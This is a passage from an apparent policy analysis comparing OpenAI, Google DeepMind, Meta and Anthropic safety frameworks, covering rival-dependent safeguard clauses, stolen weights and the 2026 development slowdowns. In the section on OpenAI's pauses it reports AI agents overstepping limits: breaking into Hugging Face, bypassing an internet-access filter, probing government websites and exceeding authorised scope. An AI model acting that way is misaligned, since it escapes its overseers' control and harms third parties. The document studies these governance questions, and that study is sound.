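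OpenAI has a second framework that could limit what the clause allows. It published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The legal framework's rules for accepting and mitigating risk contain no exception for rivals that lack safeguards. Under those rules, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk.

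OpenAI could therefore lower a safeguard under the Preparedness Framework and still have to keep it under the legal one. The legal framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it may consult market analyses and evidence from other deployed models when it assesses risk. The legal framework also mainly covers models OpenAI has released. Except for the risk that a model evades oversight, it offers less protection against weaker safeguards during internal development, where the Critical rules matter most.

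OpenAI would prefer that no developer weaken its safeguards. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with developers required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. It cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). If every developer followed such standards, a careful one would have less need for an exception.

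The proposal doesn't explain what OpenAI would do about a developer that refused to take part. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggests, would be of limited help in confirming what a rival has, and a thief that concealed its model would publish no perplexity figures. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepts that such figures are hard to compare between developers.

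### Whether a secret model counts

OpenAI has described the trigger in three places, with different wording each time.

| Text | Who triggers the clause | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Main text of the framework | "another frontier AI model developer" | "develop or release" a system with High or Critical capability |
| List of changes at the end of the framework | "another actor" | release a system that OpenAI would assess as High or Critical |
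| April 2025 announcement | "another frontier AI developer" | release a "high-risk system" |

Beta's secret copy might trigger the clause if developing a model is enough, but it can't if only a release counts. The main text should take priority, because it states the rule and the other two passages summarise it. Even then, someone could argue that Beta hasn't developed anything by copying a file. That argument would be weaker if Beta had trained the copy further to remove its refusals, because OpenAI's own rules can require a new assessment when it updates a model or enables further training. It also matters who counts, because a state intelligence agency with a stolen model is certainly an "actor" but may not be an AI developer.

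The wording matters less for High models than it first appears. The clause compares a rival's safeguards with those OpenAI has committed to, and OpenAI's main commitment before releasing a High model is to keep it secure. It doesn't need safeguards against misuse by customers until customers can use the model. If a rival kept a stolen biology model on a well-guarded computer and let ten employees use it, the rival would have broken the law and might intend serious harm, but its protections could be roughly comparable to those OpenAI requires for its own unreleased High model.

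A secret Critical model is different, because OpenAI's duties for these models apply during development. If Beta runs one without a Critical standard of protection, it is clearly doing what OpenAI has forbidden itself to do. This may be why the main text includes models that a rival merely develops. A sensible reading is that a High model normally triggers the clause when somebody releases it, while a Critical one can trigger it earlier. OpenAI hasn't said so, and it would help if it did in the rewritten framework.

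### OpenAI as the bystander

Suppose OpenAI is Gamma and Beta has secretly copied a Critical model from Alpha. In the first stage of the scenario, only Beta knows about the theft, so OpenAI can't confirm it and keeps its safeguards in place.

When the risk is misuse by outsiders, OpenAI would be right to do the same if it knew the truth. In the earlier example, a public model might already help 95 of the 100 people who want to make a weapon, but a secret copy helps none of them unless Beta gives them access. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, its model could help all 100.

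In the second stage, Alpha suspects a theft, and OpenAI might hear a rumour of it. A 40% chance that Beta has the weights would not ordinarily count as rigorous confirmation. Even strong evidence of the theft wouldn't show whether Beta could run the model or what safeguards it had added. OpenAI couldn't test any of this as a customer, because Beta isn't selling access.

Nothing changes for OpenAI in the third stage if Alpha confirms the theft and tells no one. But if Alpha or a government agency shows OpenAI convincing evidence in confidence, OpenAI may have confirmed the facts. Its promise to stay more protective than Beta would then hardly restrict it, because if Beta has no safeguards, even a filter that blocked one dangerous request in a hundred would satisfy that promise. The limit on overall risk would be almost the only restriction on how far OpenAI could reduce its safeguards.

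How well the clause worked would depend on the danger. For biological weapons, a strict assessment should rule out weaker safeguards against misuse, because the secret copy doesn't help most would-be attackers. An adjustment could be easier to justify in cybersecurity. If Beta were using the model to attack hospitals and banks, and OpenAI had restricted its own best cyber model to a few trusted users, giving more defenders access might reduce the overall risk. OpenAI could well be right to loosen its safeguard in that case, as the clause permits.

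AI self-improvement is the hardest case. Suppose OpenAI has halted work on a Critical model and learns that Beta is using a similar one to speed up its research. If OpenAI resumes with weaker protections, it adds a second risk of a model escaping human control. OpenAI could reply that leaving Beta alone in the lead is more dangerous. The framework has no method for comparing these two risks, so a company that wanted to resume could probably write a plausible assessment to justify it. It is also unclear whether the clause can shorten a halt. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the clause could be read as letting OpenAI lower that standard.

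The public conditions would make it difficult for OpenAI to relax its safeguards while protecting the secret. It could announce an adjustment without naming Beta, but people would ask what had happened, and Beta might guess the reason. OpenAI must also share information to show that its safeguards are better than Beta's, which is hard to do without describing Beta's. It might share the details only with a regulator, since the clause doesn't specify an audience. If the source of the evidence objected to that too, OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards unchanged.

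### OpenAI as the victim

If Beta steals one of OpenAI's own models, OpenAI again keeps its safeguards while it doesn't know about the theft. Once it finds out, it is better placed than anyone else to confirm the facts, because it has already tested the model and knows how dangerous it is. It only has to establish that Beta can run the copy and hasn't protected it properly.

Like Anthropic's old footnote, the clause has no exception for a danger caused by the developer's own security failure. OpenAI could cite the theft of a Critical model as a reason to weaken the safeguards on its own copy. It would be unlikely to allow a theft deliberately, since it would lose far more than it saved on safeguards. But after a theft, the managers who had failed to protect the model would have a new argument for spending less on its other protections.

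The argument could even extend to security, depending on what "safeguards" means. OpenAI lists safeguards and security controls separately in parts of the framework, but uses "safeguards" for both in its rules for Critical models. Under the broader meaning, OpenAI might decide there was little point in guarding weights that Beta already had. That would usually be a mistake, because good security could still keep the weights from a second thief, who might be more dangerous than the first or willing to publish them.

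OpenAI has also promised in the framework to check any reasonable evidence it finds that its safeguards aren't working as expected, and to review whether they are sufficient. A theft of weights would be very strong evidence of such a failure. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI prepares a report that matches each route to severe harm with the safeguards and security controls meant to block it. The theft would show that at least one of those controls had failed. OpenAI would therefore have to reconsider its security while also being allowed to consider weakening its safeguards, and the framework doesn't say which comes first.

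OpenAI would also find it difficult to use the clause while hiding the theft. If it acknowledged an adjustment, journalists and employees would want to know which developer had prompted it, and an honest answer would reveal the theft. The Safety Advisory Group's ordinary review of other companies' models would not easily solve this problem, because it covers models that others have deployed and relies on public evidence of their safeguards, which excludes a secret copy of OpenAI's own model.

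OpenAI could close much of the gap by excluding models stolen from it. A complete exclusion might go too far, since it would also prevent OpenAI from giving defenders wider access when Beta was using the stolen model for attacks. A better rule would require OpenAI to fix the security failure, and have an outside party check the fix, before lowering any other safeguard because of the stolen copy.

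## Conditional safeguards at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta compare their models with other developers' as part of their ordinary risk assessments, so the safeguards they require of themselves can change without any announcement when the rest of the field changes. Neither company has a clause that takes effect at a particular moment. OpenAI, by contrast, must announce it if it lowers its safeguards because of a reckless rival.

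### Google DeepMind's comparisons

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the latest that the company listed in July, defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. When a model reaches one of them, Google plans to use security measures to prevent theft of its weights, and deployment safeguards such as refusals and monitoring.

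Google warns that some of these measures will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It also considers other developers in several decisions.

| Google's decision | What it may compare | Which other models count |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model has reached a critical level for misuse | Harm with the model and harm without generative AI | None |
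| Whether the safeguards against misuse are enough for release | Capabilities and safeguards | Publicly available models |
| Whether to adjust a recommended security level | Capabilities and security | Publicly available models |
| Whether a model's actual security is adequate | Security | Models with similar capabilities or risks, public or not |

A rival's release can make weaker safeguards acceptable for Google's model, though the model still counts as equally dangerous. Google reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, its release probably adds little risk. For models that automate AI research, Google compares only security with its rivals and doesn't apply this reasoning to deployment safeguards. That is sensible, because a rival's poorly controlled model doesn't make Google's less likely to escape control.

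The security rule is the most lenient. Google accepts a model's security if it reaches the recommended level, or if Google otherwise judges it adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models. Weaker security at other developers can therefore lower the requirement, but stronger security can't raise it above the recommended level. Google doesn't specify which developer to compare against if their security levels differ. It notes that its actual security may often exceed its recommendations.

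For a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, Google recommends security in line with level 3 of RAND's five levels. If a rival protected a similar model only to level 2, Google could argue that level 2 was adequate. For a model that could fully automate, at roughly the same cost, the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, Google recommends level 4 but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. Google warns that unrestricted access to such a model could be catastrophic, so the recommendation that depends most openly on other developers covers the model whose theft would do the most damage.

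### Whether weak security elsewhere justifies weaker security

Google argues that expensive security achieves little if a thief can steal an equivalent model from another developer. The size of the benefit depends on how likely that other theft is. Suppose a weakly protected model has a 20% chance of being stolen in a year, a well-protected one has a 5% chance, and the two risks are independent. If a rival has weak security and Google has strong security, the chance that a thief gets at least one of the models is 1 − (0.80 × 0.95), or 24%. If both have weak security, it rises to 1 − 0.80², or 36%, so Google's stronger security would still be well worth having.

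If the rival's security is so bad that theft is 90% likely, Google's choice changes the total chance of theft only from 90.5% to 92%. If the rival has published its weights, nobody needs to steal them, so guarding an equivalent model does almost nothing to keep that capability from thieves. Google's argument is strongest in this case. But a model can also be "publicly available" if anyone can pay to use it online, even though its weights stay on the developer's computers. Google doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of availability, and its argument is much weaker when the rival's weights are private.

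### What changed in version 3.1

Google kept nearly all the conditional passages from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) but tightened some of the rules around them. Version 3.0 introduced the conditions for accepting a risk with "for example", which allowed for others. Google has removed those words, although matching other developers' security is still one way to meet the conditions. It also raised the recommended security for the misuse levels from level 2 to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

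Google also introduced lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for significant but less than severe harm. One covers models that might evade oversight. Google recommends no particular security level for these models. It only has to judge that their security is adequate, and it can do so by comparing them with other models.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the new thresholds and the higher security standard but criticises Google for relying on internal judgment and not explaining who can block a release. These problems are larger when a standard is relative to competitors, because somebody has to choose which rivals to compare with and how much weight to give them.

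The reviewer also notes that Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't appear to have written a separate framework for legal compliance, and tentatively approves of this. However, OpenAI's legal framework may limit the company's use of the exception for reckless rivals. If Google relies on one document for both purposes, it could weaken a safeguard because of a rival and still comply with its published framework.

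Google says it can't rule out that its newest model, without safeguards, is approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Gemini 4 Argon*). It says it has added safeguards in response. The security recommendations for automated research are less urgent, since Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026).

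### Meta's move away from "uniquely enable"

Meta's first policy, from February 2025, relied mainly on whether a model could "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe. In version 2, from April 2026, Meta asks instead whether the model could "substantially contribute to" one. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines a uniquely enabling model as an essential controlling factor in an outcome, and a substantially contributing model as a material factor.

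The difference matters most when several developers have similar models. No single model is then essential to someone planning an attack, but the one they use is still a material factor in the harm. Under the old test, a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could have meant that Meta's own model no longer counted as dangerous. The new test mostly prevents this.

Meta still uses the old phrase "uniquely enable" in defining Critical, its highest level of risk. It rates a model as Critical if further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if releasing the model could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce that risk in the planned release. Under the second test, a rival's model could still move Meta's from Critical to High. Meta would still have to reduce the risk before release, but the stricter conditions on continuing development would no longer apply.

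Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new policy "more rigorous", which is only partly true. More models should now count as dangerous, but Meta has replaced the Critical level's instruction to stop with one to develop the model with mitigations, and the High level's "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations".

Meta has also made the policy's scope depend less on rivals. Version 1.1 covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a dangerous model that lagged behind its rivals could fall outside the policy. The current version also covers models as advanced as one Meta has already found dangerous, and any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

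### What Meta counts as already available

Meta is inconsistent about whether its comparisons include rivals' models. An outcome can be on its list of catastrophes only if it would be impossible with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. For most of its cyberattack scenarios, Meta similarly compares the cost or time with what would be feasible without frontier AI. A rival's release of a frontier model doesn't change either baseline, because both exclude such models.

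Meta may run uplift studies, which test how much a model helps people complete a task. It defines the control group as people with access to textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". Suppose 10% of volunteers succeed with books and the internet, 40% succeed when they can also use a rival's public model, and 45% succeed when they can use Meta's model instead. Meta's model adds 35 percentage points compared with no AI, but only five compared with the rival's model. Meta doesn't specify which figure decides whether its model is a material factor, and a company that wanted to release the model would prefer the five-point figure.

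Some of Meta's other standards are fixed, so they don't fall when a competitor does worse. Meta gives the example of a test made up of requests that could help someone make biological weapons. A model must refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against typical attempts to get around its safeguards.

Competitors could also affect Meta's security less directly, because Meta promises to prevent theft of Critical models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta may consider a measure impracticable if its rivals aren't also paying for it. Its commitment for High models has no such qualification, even though they are less dangerous.

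### How the standard can move without notice

Suppose Google releases a model in January with safeguards that block 99% of dangerous requests. In March a rival releases a similar model with almost no safeguards. When Google assesses its next model in April, it takes the rival's model into account and decides that blocking 90% is enough. Google can do this under its existing policy, without invoking an exception or announcing that the requirement has fallen.

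Even people inside Google might struggle to say how much of the change was due to the rival, because Google considers other public models alongside the size of the release, the record of past misuse and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Outsiders can at least ask whether a company has used a clause like OpenAI's, but if they asked Google, it could truthfully answer that it had made its usual assessment.

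In principle, Google should also require more of its own model if the rival fixes its safeguards. But Google doesn't promise to reassess its model whenever a rival improves. It mainly does so when its own models become materially more capable or when its monitoring reveals a problem. Google could therefore keep a lower standard after the rival has fixed its safeguards.

Meta has promised more public evidence. It plans to publish a preparedness report with each major release, including results for comparable models and the reasons for its decision. A careful reader might be able to tell from the report if Meta had relied on a rival's weak safeguards, although Meta can redact trade secrets.

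### A secret copy, a leak and a resale

Suppose Google or Meta is Gamma, the bystander, and Beta has secretly copied Alpha's model. Neither company should lower its safeguards against misuse in any of the three stages, because Google compares its model only with publicly available ones, and Meta can't give volunteers in a control group a model that Beta keeps private. This is the right result, and Google's wording is better on this point than OpenAI's, which may count a model that a rival has developed but not released.

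If Beta leaked the weights publicly, Google could argue that releasing a similar model adds little risk, and people in Meta's control group could use the leaked model. The benefit Meta measured in the earlier example might then fall from 35 points to five. Both companies should still allow for how easy each model is to use, since a leaked file, unlike a chatbot, can't be used on just any phone.

A resale is harder to classify. If Beta sells copies to three criminal groups, the model isn't publicly available, but Google's and Meta's safeguards do less to stop those groups while remaining just as useful against everyone else. A sensible assessment would consider each group of attackers separately. Meta could do this because its scenarios already distinguish between high-skilled and low-skilled attackers.

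The theft causes more trouble for Google's security. While it remains hidden, Google might judge its own security adequate because it matches Alpha's, unaware that Alpha's has already failed. In the first stage, Alpha also believes its security is adequate. In the third, Alpha knows about the theft but tells no one, so Google may keep matching a standard that Beta has learned to defeat.

If Google learns of the theft, its rule for judging whether security is adequate could produce an even worse result, because the rule isn't limited to public models. Read literally, it would allow Google to cite Beta's badly guarded copy to justify weaker security of its own. A second thief would then have two easy targets, and another theft would create another badly guarded copy to cite. Google could prevent this by excluding stolen models from the comparison and not relying on any developer's security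 until it had asked about breaches.

If Google is the victim, its policy gives it better reasons to strengthen its protections than to relax them. The policy's definition of misuse includes harm from stolen models, and Google may revise its assessments after an incident. Google also aims to inform governments when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and Beta's copy could well meet that description. Governments might then learn what was kept secret in the third stage, but Google says only that it "may also consider" telling other organisations, so Gamma might still hear nothing.

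Meta would also have reason to become stricter if Beta stole one of its models. Meta's criteria for rating a model Critical for chemical and biological weapons include whether it could meaningfully contribute to an attack before its full release, including through theft of the weights. A confirmed theft would be strong evidence of that danger, and Meta could continue development only with enough safeguards to bring the risk back down. If Meta had already published the weights, Beta would not have needed to steal them, and every other developer could have included the model in its comparisons from the day of release.

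## The slowdowns of 2026 and whether any competitor clause was used

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in the second half of 2026, and neither cited a competitor clause as the reason. OpenAI paused because its models had misbehaved or might be too dangerous. Anthropic delayed its next model to improve security and alignment. Competition still mattered to both companies, mostly because waiting could let rivals gain ground and because it supported the case for rules that would bind everyone.

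### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. That pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

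In August, OpenAI acted much as a plain if-then commitment would require. Under its Preparedness Framework, it must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards, whatever its rivals are doing. It started holding work back before it was sure the model was Critical.

A second pause came in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Both accounts concern OpenAI's control of its own agents. So does a Reuters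 report, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals would have helped little here even if a rival had qualified. If a rival's badly guarded model already gives dangerous advice, another source of it may add little risk, but OpenAI's agents are no less likely to break into somebody's computers. The Charter's promise to stop competing didn't apply either, because OpenAI meant to resume its work and wasn't assisting anyone. Competitors came up only in November, when OpenAI complained that the September pause had put it at a disadvantage.

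### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators embedded with them nearly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

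Anthropic committed to taking the first step whatever its rivals did, but the other two need other people's agreement. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI backed the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it.

The essay had no obvious effect on Anthropic's release schedule. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about the company's promises, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and two more models on 9 November.

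### What Anthropic delayed in November

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to announce several changes. The Associated Press, Scripps News and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describe them.

| Change | Stated reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model, the first and largest stage of its training, moves from November to January | Better security for the weights and better alignment | When Anthropic is satisfied with its progress, and not before January |
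| No general release of new frontier models | Anthropic needs to get better at flagging misuse | When it has |
| A new model that advances the frontier can't help with research on more capable models | Time for people to study the model before it helps build the next one | After 14 days |

Anthropic is using the extra weeks to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay to training and that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety."

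Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay to investors. According to Tech Trenches, which takes this to be the same delay, Anthropic wrote that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights against theft. The filing also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. It described competition as a business risk and did not suggest that competitors' position had started the delay or would end it.

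Amodei calls the changes "voluntary and unilateral" first steps towards the laws he wants, which suggests that Appendix A of the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require them. But Anthropic could have been under a duty it didn't mention, so it is still worth checking whether the appendix applied.

### Whether Anthropic had a highly capable model

Both duties to delay in Appendix A concern highly capable models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The best outside evidence on that threshold comes from METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from mid-August with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

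METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes several of the supporting findings. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause of the speedup. Staff told it that AI helped mainly by assisting human researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, though it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data arrived.

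The benchmark estimate of 1.9 depends a good deal on method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

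Readers can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that even the evaluators couldn't always tell what the redacted evidence meant, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR also went back to Anthropic's August risk report, which put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic admitted in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. KSL reported that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR still agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that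 the catastrophic risks from the July models were low.

Doubling the old rate isn't quite enough to cross the threshold, because progress must also be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate has gone from 1 to 2, AI explains 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the rate would be 1.2, and 2 is only about 1.7 times that. At the same 80% share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to cross the threshold. This is a crude way to divide the credit. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the study as her colleagues', reads the evidence less strictly and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

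Whether Appendix A could have required a delay depends on the date. Anthropic had decided to delay pretraining by 26 October, when its latest published position was that the speed-up fell short of the threshold. On that position, Appendix A could not yet have required a delay unless Anthropic already expected to cross the threshold imminently. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, relying partly on what it expected from future models. By 30 November, it had a highly capable model as it defines the term, or would soon have one.

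### Whether Anthropic was clearly ahead

The duty to wait while ahead applies only if there is also clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model. Amodei's own estimates suggest otherwise, since they put Anthropic's closest American rivals only a few months away. The gap to Chinese models is larger, at six to twelve months at most, but that doesn't satisfy the condition because the appendix counts every competitor.

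Google was also moving quickly. It had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a site openly scornful of Amodei's plan. Google says Neon ranks first on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own successors.

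None of this shows that Google has crossed a threshold like Anthropic's. A company can have a good coding agent without doubling its research progress, and Google's safety report on an earlier Gemini 4 model had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. But Anthropic would need clear evidence that Google won't cross one soon, and that evidence is very hard to get when Google ships four frontier models in about a month.

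Anthropic may privately believe it is well ahead. The Indian Express reported that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and these account for much of the measured acceleration. If Anthropic's rivals are speeding up less, its lead could be growing. But rivals have unreleased models too, and METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so it can't show whether Google or OpenAI has sped up just as much.

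The other duty to delay applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained their risks. That doesn't fit either, because OpenAI had just shelved a model that exceeded its authority in tests, and it said publicly in November that it didn't know what standards other companies were following.

Anthropic's delay almost certainly fell outside Appendix A. Even if it had applied, six weeks of security work wouldn't have been enough without the strong safety argument the appendix requires.

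An earlier delay looks more like the kind the appendix was written for. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But by its own published assessment, Anthropic hadn't crossed the research threshold by August, so the appendix didn't require that delay either.

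### Waiting outside the clause

Anthropic's delays are evidence that it will sometimes wait longer than its competitor clauses indicate. The delays also weaken its case for making the general duty conditional. In February, Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe. In November, it delayed a model alone while Google was still releasing new ones, and said the delay would make its models safer.

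The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would keep most of its lead through a short delay but not a long one. If the nearest American rival is three months, or 13 weeks, behind, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. If a Chinese rival is 26 to 52 weeks behind, the same delay would use up between 12% and 23%. These are upper limits, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits. This may explain why Amodei could call six weeks "substantial" and still accept it, but wouldn't accept a year.

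A voluntary delay is less useful to other developers than a promise, because they couldn't have predicted it from the policy and can't tell when it will end. Under Appendix A, a rival could at least ask whether Anthropic still believed it had a lead, but the present delay depends only on whether Anthropic is satisfied. Tech Trenches adds that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts, so they can't confirm that the date moved. The blog's author believes it did, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator could check this if Anthropic gave it access to the training schedule and let it publish the dates. Mowshowitz writes that such evaluators aren't getting the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

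A voluntary delay has one advantage over the wait clause. It doesn't lapse automatically when a rival catches up, so Anthropic can finish its security work even in a close race. But if a company trains a model and then holds back its release, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the finished weights sit on its computers for months, where a thief can copy them. If it delays training until its defences are ready, there are no weights to steal in the meantime. Appendix A contains no preference for delaying training over delaying release, although delaying training is plainly better when theft is the concern.

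### Whether waiting helps rivals

The obvious objection to a slowdown is that a careful company gives a less careful one time to gain on it. Freedom Bunker mocks the idea that China would hold back its own models, and quotes a commentator who mentioned Google's apparent progress on self-improvement alongside Amodei's plea for the government to stop it.

Amodei accepts much of this. He thinks stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also wants to stay in front because Anthropic hopes to start what he calls a Race to the Top, in which good practices spread because staff and customers reward them. He thinks a leader has more influence over other companies, and a company that waits too long loses some of that influence.

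But he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field, and that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic can set an example from second or joint first place, the case for staying in front at the expense of safety is weaker than the company makes it sound. Waiting may then have a smaller downside than it appears to, since rivals have less to catch up with when the leader slows down.

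How much an actual delay helps rivals is hard to measure. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence that investors didn't expect Google to dominate the market. Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider was adding the shares to its indexes at that day's close, so index funds had to buy them regardless of the delay.

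Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold Chinese developers back, and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz, who summarises the argument, would go further. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, which would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause is about rivals.

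### Amodei's case for binding everyone

Amodei wants Congress to decide when AI developers must wait, rather than leaving the decision to each company. His five principles for a law are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The last would block developers from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. He argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted by Mowshowitz. He thinks a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for carelessness.

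The speed limit, the most concrete proposal, would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the wait would similarly limit the pace of development. If each model builds its successor, the time per generation is the wait plus the time the work takes. As AI gets faster, the work might shrink from 180 days to 60 and then to 20. With a 90-day wait, generations would take 270, 150 and then 110 days, and there could never be more than about four a year. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow up to 26. The limit works only if regulators can tell which models count as new, because a developer could try to pass off a large advance as a series of small updates. Developers could also keep using older models for research during the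 wait.

Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment, but it is plausibly also about as long as Anthropic thinks it can wait if its competitors don't. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 resembles the division in the Responsible Scaling Policy between what Anthropic will do by itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. A law would remove the reason for that division, at least among American companies, because a developer that waited would know that its domestic rivals had to wait too.

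Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. Freedom Bunker reports his objection that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects the large companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep newcomers out. The first objection has some merit, since an agency that could extend the waiting period indefinitely would have great power over private companies. The second is weaker while the rules cover only frontier models, because a start-up would face them only once it was close to the leaders. Even so, the cost of complying at that point could well help keep it from catching up.

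Congress also can't bind Chinese laboratories, which is why Amodei's September plan included an agreement with China. And a company secretly running a stolen model would have a strong incentive not to report when it started using the model for research. Unless inspectors could find the copy, the waiting period would slow only the developers that obeyed the law.

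## What a developer can learn about a rival's stolen model

A regulator enforcing Amodei's waiting period would have to find any stolen copies. A developer applying a competitor clause has the same problem but, unlike a regulator, can't search a rival's computers. It depends on five kinds of evidence, and the easiest kinds to get are about models that somebody has already released.

| Evidence | What it could show if Beta runs the copy only in private | Who has it |
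|---|---|---|
| Releases and benchmark scores | How good Beta's older public models are | Everyone |
| Estimates of computing power | How heavily Beta could use a copy, but not whether it has one | Anyone who studies chips and data centres |
| The victim's own detection | That somebody took the weights, and perhaps who | Alpha |
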